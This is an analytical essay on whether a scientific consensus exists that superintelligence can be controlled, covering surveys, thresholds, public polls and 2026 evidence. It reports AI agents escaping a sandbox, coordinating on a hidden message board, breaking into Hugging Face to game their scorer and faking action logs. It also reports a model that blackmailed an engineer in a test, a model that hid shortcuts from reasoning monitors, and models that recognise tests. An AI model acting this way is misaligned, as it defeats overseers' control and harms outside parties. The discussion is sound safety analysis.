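In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82% of the earth scientists they surveyed thought human activity was significantly changing global temperatures. Among those who published mainly on climate, 75 out of 77 thought so. Agreement was highest among the people who knew the subject best, which is a good argument for asking specialists.

In AI the obvious specialists are safety researchers, and many of them took up the subject because they were already worried. Philosophy has a similar problem. In a 2009 survey, about 15% of academic philosophers accepted or leaned towards the existence of God, compared with about 70% of philosophers of religion. Perhaps the specialists know stronger arguments, but believers are also more likely to choose the field.

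Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at Harvard, surveyed before the event began, gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the surveys, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most.

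Machine-learning researchers in general are a less self-selected group, but many have barely looked at the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's argument that a system with almost any goal will try to survive and gain power. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

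The best approach is probably to survey both safety specialists and ordinary machine-learning researchers, and count their answers separately. If both groups came to trust a method of control, it would be hard to attribute the result to the choice of respondents.

### Whether company employees count

Employees of the leading companies have worked with models that outsiders have never seen, so a consensus that ignored them would be badly informed. In July 2026, 1,171 of these employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that progress might outrun people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Two months later, Paul Christiano of Anthropic wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Semafor reported.

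Employees' salaries and shares also depend on their companies staying in business, so their warnings are more persuasive than their reassurances. Some critics, however, suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Medicine handles such conflicts of interest sensibly. When the US Food and Drug Administration asks a committee of outside experts about a new drug, the manufacturer's scientists present their data and answer questions, but they don't vote.

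### What to ask them

A researcher could believe that somebody will eventually work out how to control a superintelligence, that nobody knows how now, and that the companies would cut corners even if they did know. This researcher might answer either yes or no when asked whether superintelligence "can be developed safely". Hinton presumably wants to know whether scientists have a method, since the possibility of one would be little comfort. A survey would have to ask explicitly whether a method exists now.

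Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change survey results. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how probable it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The second probability should not be higher than the first, because any outcome caused by uncontrollable AI is also caused by AI. The people who read about losing control probably had a more vivid danger in mind.

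Some researchers reject this kind of question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of how its questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, also objects to asking for probabilities. It reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open-ended question. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam took the answers to suggest that researchers are not concerned about that threat.

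The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher whose first worry about AI is disinformation may also put the chance of extinction at 5%.

### One survey and three wordings

Suppose a consensus requires 90% agreement. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers in the UCL survey thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The remaining 4% or so presumably didn't know or didn't answer. None of these three opinions would count as a consensus by that standard.

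| Statement | Who counts as agreeing | Share | Reaches 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI outweigh its risks | Those who said benefits were greater | 54% | No |
| The benefits of AI are at least as great as its risks | Those who said benefits were greater or equal | 87% | No |
| It is not the case that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits | Everyone except those who said risks were greater | 91% | Yes |

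The last two statements mean almost the same thing. The consensus appears only because the final row counts people with no opinion as agreeing. Anyone who could choose the wording after seeing the answers could choose the result. Whoever runs such a survey should therefore publish the question and the rule for counting undecided people beforehand.

None of these statements is about superintelligence. The 2023 survey comes closer, but its results fall far short of a consensus on safety. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. So at most about 62% thought the chance was below 10%, and even a risk just below 10% would be far from safe.

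### How much agreement

For a decision that might be irreversible, a bar of 90% or 95% of experts seems about right, though the exact figure is arbitrary. A bare majority would allow a company to go ahead while 49% of the experts expected a disaster. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, since nearly every field has a few people who never accept the majority view. For a similar reason, English law has since 1967 let judges accept a verdict agreed by ten of twelve jurors, partly so that one bribed or frightened juror could not block a conviction.

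Surveys are a poor way to show that a field has reached a threshold such as 90% agreement. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 responded, and the UCL team's response rate was 4%. Even if every AI Impacts respondent had declared superintelligence safe, concluding that 90% of the field agreed would mean assuming that the 85% who didn't respond thought much the same. People who ignore a survey about AI risk may well differ from people who fill it in. An assessment panel of named scientists avoids this problem, though the choice of members then matters a lot.

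### Whether agreement must rest on tests

Experts can agree about something that nobody has measured under the right conditions, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb did. They were some of the best weapons physicists in the world, and they expected a yield of about six megatons when the United States tested the bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb yielded fifteen megatons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

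A consensus on superintelligence safety should therefore rest on experiments that a safety method could have failed. For instance, one team might secretly train a model to pursue a harmful goal and challenge another team to find it. Rating evidence and agreement separately, as the IPCC does, would show when scientists agreed strongly on little evidence. An expert's confidence that somebody will solve the problem in time would not count toward that consensus, however many colleagues shared it.

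### Where expert opinion stands

The nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed include China but not the United States, where most of the leading companies are. The writers had full control over the text, so diplomats could not weaken it as they can at the IPCC, but no government has had to endorse the findings.

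Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific problem and say it is unclear whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems become more capable. They also found that testing had become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes. They report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. They found too little evidence to say whether the abilities and tendencies of present systems would grow into a real risk of losing control.

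This is close to an official finding that Hinton's condition is unmet, and people with opposing views contributed to the report. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence, were senior advisers, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group.

Parts of the report are already out of date because it uses evidence published before December 2025. At that time, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the report concluded that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. The following summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident weakens the argument that AI lacks the abilities needed for a loss of control, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about that risk.

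Researchers agree more on what to work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its priorities assessing the risk of loss of control and verifying that systems work as specified. People who call these research priorities evidently think the research is unfinished. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further and claim a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that people should address. That is plausible if it means only that the threat deserves attention, as 78% of the smaller survey's respondents thought, but false if it means that most researchers expect a catastrophe.

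Opinion may be moving towards Hinton. The UCL team asked its questions in the summer of 2024, before companies released models that reason step by step at length. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, a researcher could favour this to protect jobs or elections without believing that nobody can build superintelligence safely.

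Academics also tend to be cautious, which makes their silence hard to interpret. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces this caution to the "AI winters", when researchers had a bad reputation for promising too much. Its author, an academic who attended a safety event in October, found that some colleagues now expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, yet seem to live as they did before. They probably would not say in a survey that superintelligence is safe, but they might not respond to the survey at all. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now on the risks and the best ways to address them, would give contradictory answers with no clear majority.

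### Researchers who think the danger is overstated

Yann LeCun is the most prominent of the researchers who disagree with Hinton. In a July 2025 interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that LeCun thinks language models can't become powerful enough to be a serious threat, because they learn mostly from text, a limited source of knowledge, and they have no model of the world and cannot plan. LeCun also thinks an AI is unlikely to turn against people unless somebody designs bad intentions into it. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said his friend LeCun believes that people build these systems and will build them to be obedient.

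Hinton replied to Thompson that AI was improving in all those areas. He also pointed to a model that had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off, which nobody had trained it to do. Testers had set up the scenario, which was fictional, so the blackmail is evidence of what a model might do rather than of harm already done. But it is also evidence against the idea that a model behaves badly only if it has a bad designer.

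LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan looks weaker after the break-in at Hugging Face. He could still be right that they will never become superintelligent. That would make superintelligence more distant, but it would not mean that scientists know how to control one. LeCun proposes restricting AI systems to objectives and guardrails that humans give them, and he might well vote yes if asked whether superintelligence can be developed safely. His vote would be a forecast, because nobody has tested his proposal on anything close to a superintelligence.

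In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them around it. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. They argue that people can limit the power of even a very intelligent system by restricting its permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They oppose attempts to keep AI in a few hands because these would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope when a safeguard fails.

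This is a good argument about an AI that can't be used in a hospital until the hospital approves it. It is less convincing about one that escapes while its developers are testing it, and an AI company can use its own models for research long before hospitals adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that the company should then restrict permissions more tightly, but the Statement requires agreement that companies will do this, not just that they should.

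At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is confident that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Hinton called both this view and LeCun's extreme in an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post. He described his own 10% to 20% estimate as "just gut".

### Does the condition give a minority a veto?

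If consensus requires 90% agreement, slightly more than a tenth of the experts could block superintelligence indefinitely. Some of them might be stubborn, and some might have built careers on the danger. This is a fair objection to any high threshold.

But without a consensus requirement, an even smaller minority makes the decision, because the most confident company can go ahead alone. Suppose superintelligence is unsafe, and ten companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Everyone else then bears the risk, including the companies that judged correctly.

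Experts could also stop doubters from raising the standard of proof later by agreeing now on what results would satisfy them. Anyone who went back on that agreement would have to explain why. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that experts could soon agree on sufficient conditions for continuing development, even though they disagree about the risks themselves. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar when they matched precautions to experiments without settling how dangerous recombinant DNA was.

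Scientists may never reach the consensus that the condition requires. The decisive test of a method for controlling superintelligence might be to build one, which the condition forbids. Climate scientists needed decades to agree, even though they could already measure the planet they were studying. If tests on weaker systems never persuade enough experts, a ban with this condition would last forever, and its supporters should admit that. They could reply that it would be unwise to go ahead if experts were still unpersuaded after all that work.

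### A consensus can be wrong

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move. He was essentially right, but geologists mostly rejected his theory for about fifty years. Experts on superintelligence could be just as wrong, and if they agreed that it was safe, governments might become less cautious.

This doesn't refute Hinton's claim that building superintelligence without a consensus would be very foolish, since he did not say that a consensus would make it wise. Suppose a consensus of this quality were wrong only once in a thousand times, and each mistake led to loss of control within the following century. The average risk would be one in 100,000 per year, a thousand times Stuart Russell's proposed limit. So agreement among experts could not replace a quantitative safety case.

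Experts could also mistakenly withhold agreement from a method that works. People would then miss whatever a safe superintelligence could have given them in the meantime, including medical treatments, and the loss could be large. Scientists can correct this mistake later, as the biologists did when they relaxed their rules, but they may not be able to correct the mistake of endorsing a method that fails.

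### Public buy-in

The Statement also requires strong public buy-in, a condition Hinton left out in September. There is little sign of it. In the poll that accompanied the Statement, only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, according to figures quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The 64% who opposed building superhuman AI for now included people who would wait for proof that it was safe and controllable, and people who never wanted it. Scientific consensus might win over the first group but not the second.

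Later polls by organisations that were not campaigning for the Statement had similar results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range is partly due to wording, which differed in every poll. Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In a September poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

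CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported, however, that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. This is consistent with the Statement, since a prohibition on superintelligence would leave existing AI in use. But it is also consistent with pursuing superintelligence more slowly, so it does not favor either side. To measure buy-in properly, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would want superintelligence built if scientists agreed that it was safe. The poll would also have to include people outside the United States, since they would live with the consequences too.

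The public can reject a technology that experts are ready to switch on. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s and then held a referendum on whether to use it. In November 1978, 50.5% voted no, and the plant has never produced nuclear power. Austrians could safely vote that late because a reactor poses little danger until its chain reaction starts. A vote on superintelligence, like a regulator's approval, would have to come before training began.

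## What the evidence from current AI systems shows

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so scientists who want to know whether people could control one have to study weaker systems. The evidence from 2026 includes a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out on another company and several experiments in training models to behave better. The attack supports part of Hinton's account of how people could lose control of AI. Some of the experiments are more encouraging, but nobody knows whether their results would hold for a much more capable system.

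### From an ordinary goal to a conflict with people

Hinton's carbon dioxide example illustrates his argument about sub-goals. An agent asked to reduce carbon dioxide would need money, computing power and some influence over what power stations and factories emit. It would also need to keep running, because it couldn't reduce anything once switched off. People would then be in the way, because they burn the fuel and can switch off the agent.

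The really smart agent in Hinton's example avoids this conflict by working out what people meant. But as Ma reported, Hinton thought a more intelligent system might be safer if its main concern were human well-being, and "at present, their main concern is not our well-being". Their main concern is whatever goal someone has given them. A system could understand what people want without caring about it, as a fraudster does with his victim.

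When the hosts of One Decision suggested an off switch in 2025, Hinton called the idea sensible. But he warned that a smarter system might talk people out of using the switch, or might by then be running the data centres and able to interfere with the switch itself. He compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who is safe only if he can be sure that the cub won't want to kill him when it grows up.

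Developers can't simply program a system to want the right things either, because a neural network gets its behaviour from training. Hinton told the same hosts that the training data for current chatbots includes the diaries of serial killers.

A chess program plans moves far better than any person, but it has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because its planning covers only the board. Language models have learned about computers, passwords and engineers, so they could in principle work out that more access would help and then try to get it. Before the summer of 2026, much of the evidence that they would do so came from fictional scenarios, such as the one in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer.

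### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software security flaws. It used a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had not given the agents internet access.

Agents stuck on a problem found a way to leave messages for one another on one of OpenAI's internal services, and then a way onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed. Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one and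 obtained some private data.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but the released GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

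The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and not to steal the answers, as is usually assumed. Within four hours the agents had a trick that produced the answer to any problem. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them no points.

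### What OpenAI missed

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruders had affected its data. An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents only on 19 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

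Staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May one team noticed an agent using a message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July the security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, and it wiped the message board while rebuilding the affected service. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had used the board to communicate. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

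OpenAI has since said that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot. It also argued that ordinary precautions would have helped. When it gave the agents the instructions and software normally used with ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running such monitoring on these tests.

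Both findings are good news about present models, but OpenAI made them after its staff knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A monitor that detects last summer's attack may still miss a new one.

### The September disclosures

Over the following weeks OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that they included several cyberattacks, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and that agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The Australian government complained that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system.

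Some cases were much less serious. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described agents that found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do. Other agents found keys for accessing data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information.

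Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the known cases of agents breaking containment formed one cluster in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed test procedures, which the company had since dropped. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports his argument, which he made in an interview with MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the cases are mostly evidence of one company's carelessness that spring.

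On 20 September, a month after OpenAI had announced tighter security, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. The harm was trivial, but the agent had got past the improved controls, and OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as admitting that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security".

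### How far the attack supports Hinton

Hinton concluded from the Hugging Face attack that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to deceive human researchers about what they had done. He is plainly right about the collaboration, but the investigators found that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents practised faking records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes, but they did this to fool the scorer. The fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts. Hinton therefore overstates the agents' motive to deceive humans, though this matters less in practice because a good enough forgery would mislead a human reader too.

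The attack is better evidence for his argument about sub-goals. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access that might help the whole group. No tester had written a script to tempt them into this, unlike in the blackmail scenario.

Some agents in the tests volunteered to end their own runs because doing so would send the others information about the scorer, and OpenAI describes no resistance when its staff began shutting the tests down. This episode is therefore not evidence that AI systems seek to survive. It is still compatible with Hinton's argument, in which survival is only a means to a goal, so an agent would give up survival when something else served the goal better.

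Habit, rather than sub-goals, may largely explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had rewarded them for it. A habit would be easier to fix because a company can stop rewarding it, whereas power is useful to a model however it is trained. The agents' written reasoning contains signs of both explanations, and I would not expect one incident to distinguish between them.

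The transcripts also bear on Hinton's point about a smarter system that understands what people meant. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get the solution. A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's computers until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others read the message board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". All of these agents had some grasp of what people would want, but it restrained only some of them.

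### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Researchers can try to make good behaviour more reliable through training, and the best-documented attempt this year came from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with two older Claude models. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

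The researchers first gave the model about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also explained its ethical reasons. The researchers then tried scenarios in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, which are less similar to the test.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (short chunks of text) | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
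|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The effects of training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) also extended to other situations. In a separate experiment, this combination cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories described situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation.

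Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered its misbehaviour there but not in separate audits. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that trained this way could end up with an excellent score that no longer showed how its model behaved outside the test.

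Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, which is close to what happened at OpenAI. They also don't fully understand why the methods work. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution. They put two models through identical alignment training, and the models ended up with different values depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had studied beforehand.

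Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, was more pessimistic in December. In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, in which some of the training also failed to carry over. It is hard for developers to know beforehand whether their training will carry over. Researchers can find out by testing today's models in new situations, but they would want to know before a superintelligence encountered such situations.

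### Reading a model's reasoning

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on this reasoning to work out why the agents acted as they did. The written reasoning is probably the most useful safety tool developers currently have, and a company can accidentally damage it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google, while training a model, mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the penalty was working. The training had partly taught the model to leave evidence of its shortcuts out of its reasoning,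 which can happen without any intention to deceive. Google gives the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody makes this mistake. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a set of forum notes on the Google DeepMind researcher's views, reports that he expects monitoring will probably remain possible for about four more years.

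The alternative is to inspect the network's internal activity directly. Lindsey's team once mainly aimed to understand these mechanisms completely. Over the past year they have moved towards work that could help with safety within about eighteen months, including methods for catching misbehaviour that doesn't show up in a model's written output. That is a sensible response to urgent problems, but it also means that a full explanation of how a frontier model works, which would greatly help anyone writing a safety case, is still a long way off.

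### The reassuring results

Most frontier models behave well most of the time. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to, though in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that earlier Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the AI running the test tried to provoke them. Some of that misbehaviour came from excessive role-playing, which is less worrying than a settled wish to do harm.

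In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned". He expected that choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection and those of a typical person would be a close call, but he would probably pick Claude.

A 2% rate of misbehavior is low for one agent but not for a large team. If each of a hundred agents independently had a 2% chance of misbehaving, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This figure overstates the danger in everyday use, because testers design their scenarios to tempt the model and ordinary work rarely does. It also understates the danger in a case like July's, where the agents weren't independent and hundreds copied what one had discovered.

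### Systems smarter than their testers

Hubinger is nevertheless very worried about future systems, and it is reasonable to share his worry while being encouraged by today's models. Those models are safe partly because they are not capable enough to do much harm. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) based its argument about Claude Opus 4 on three claims: the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, was poor at deception on such tasks, and had no consistent dangerous goals. Only the claim about goals could also be true of a superintelligence.

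The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous input" for a situation in which an AI that went rogue could succeed (*Giving AIs safe motivations*, 2025). Developers can't safely test a system in such a situation, because if it behaves badly, the catastrophe will already have happened. They have to observe it where it can't succeed and hope that it behaves the same way on dangerous inputs.

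Testing whether a system is trustworthy gets harder as systems improve. Suppose testers think a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or deceptive, where a deceptive system behaves well only when it predicts that people could stop it. A trustworthy system passes every test, while a deceptive one fails only if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity to misbehave. If it makes that mistake in 5% of tests, its chance of passing a hundred tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a perfect record is strong evidence of trustworthiness. If a smarter system makes the mistake only once in 10,000 tests, its chance of passing all hundred is 99%, and a perfect record reduces the testers' suspicion only from 50% to about 49.75%.

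Current models' reactions to testing are hard to predict. A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* noted that recognising a test sometimes made the models behave better and sometimes worse, as when one concluded that it was supposed to demonstrate its skill at deception. Removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions also reduced sabotage, so the bad results depend partly on how testers word their scenarios.

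Failures in current models won't necessarily carry over to a superintelligence either. Some dangerous behaviour comes from stupidity, as Hinton's twist illustrates. A smarter system might not break into a company to fool a check that doesn't exist, or it might break in without being noticed. The evidence from 2026 shows that developers cannot yet reliably control the systems they have, which makes a claim to control much more capable ones hard to believe, but it can't establish that nobody will ever control them. Kutasov and colleagues, whose results are among the most encouraging, still call the alignment of superintelligent models "an unsolved problem".

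### AI as a safety researcher

Carlsmith puts much of his hope in using AI to make AI safer, including by automating alignment research. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, people could use a generation they trust to study the next one.

AI has already done some useful work of this kind. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then revised the advice to fit its constitution. When the researchers left out that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude therefore did the most important step in one of the year's best alignment results, across a whole dataset, but people chose the problem, designed the method and checked the outcome. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research and development while people remain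 involved, with no significant acceleration of the whole process.

Some of this work is easy to check. If researchers hide a flaw in a model and ask an AI to find it, they can tell whether it succeeded. They can't check as directly whether a training method will still work in a system smarter than any they have built. An AI that had learned to satisfy its graders might argue convincingly that the method would work, whether or not it would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put most of their effort into a similar task, making bad answers look legitimate.

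AI can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If it doubles the pace of both safety and capabilities research, superintelligence and a method for controlling it would each arrive in half the time, but in the same order. To change the order, developers would have to devote a larger share of their AI use to safety research or hold back capabilities while safety research caught up. Hinton's condition allows this, since scientists could use existing models to look for a method of control.

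## Why no company now meets the condition

Hinton's condition requires agreement among scientists, so a company cannot meet it by announcing that its own researchers are satisfied. It can, however, give other scientists evidence they can check. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, did this in 2020, when it entered its program AlphaFold in a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers chose proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. Many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the measurements, and DeepMind published the method and code the following year. Biologists believed the result because outsiders had set the test and could then check the work.

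To contribute to a scientific consensus on superintelligence safety, a company would need a published plan for keeping superintelligence safe, evidence that outsiders can examine, and independent evaluation. It would also need to commit to stopping if the plan failed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each offer some of this, but none has a plan that the wider field accepts as sufficient.

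### Plans for superintelligence

OpenAI once had the most explicit plan. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team intended to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human and use it to do much of the remaining work. Its two leaders, Jan Leike and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

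Google DeepMind researchers published a long paper on technical safety in April 2025. They proposed training models to pursue the right aims and also monitoring them in case the training has failed. They limited the paper to systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is a sensible place to start, but superintelligence would be far more capable than those systems.

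Anthropic has published a lot of alignment research, including experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, but they still consider the alignment of superintelligent models unsolved. Meta has published much less about superintelligence. When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in July 2025 that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone, he spent about two sentences on safety and promised to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks".

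A panel of outside experts grades the companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers planning for loss of control. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, the companies could refute this grade by publishing a plan that other scientists found convincing.

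### Promises to stop

Each of the four companies has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks are the closest thing the companies have to a commitment to stop, but they have large gaps.

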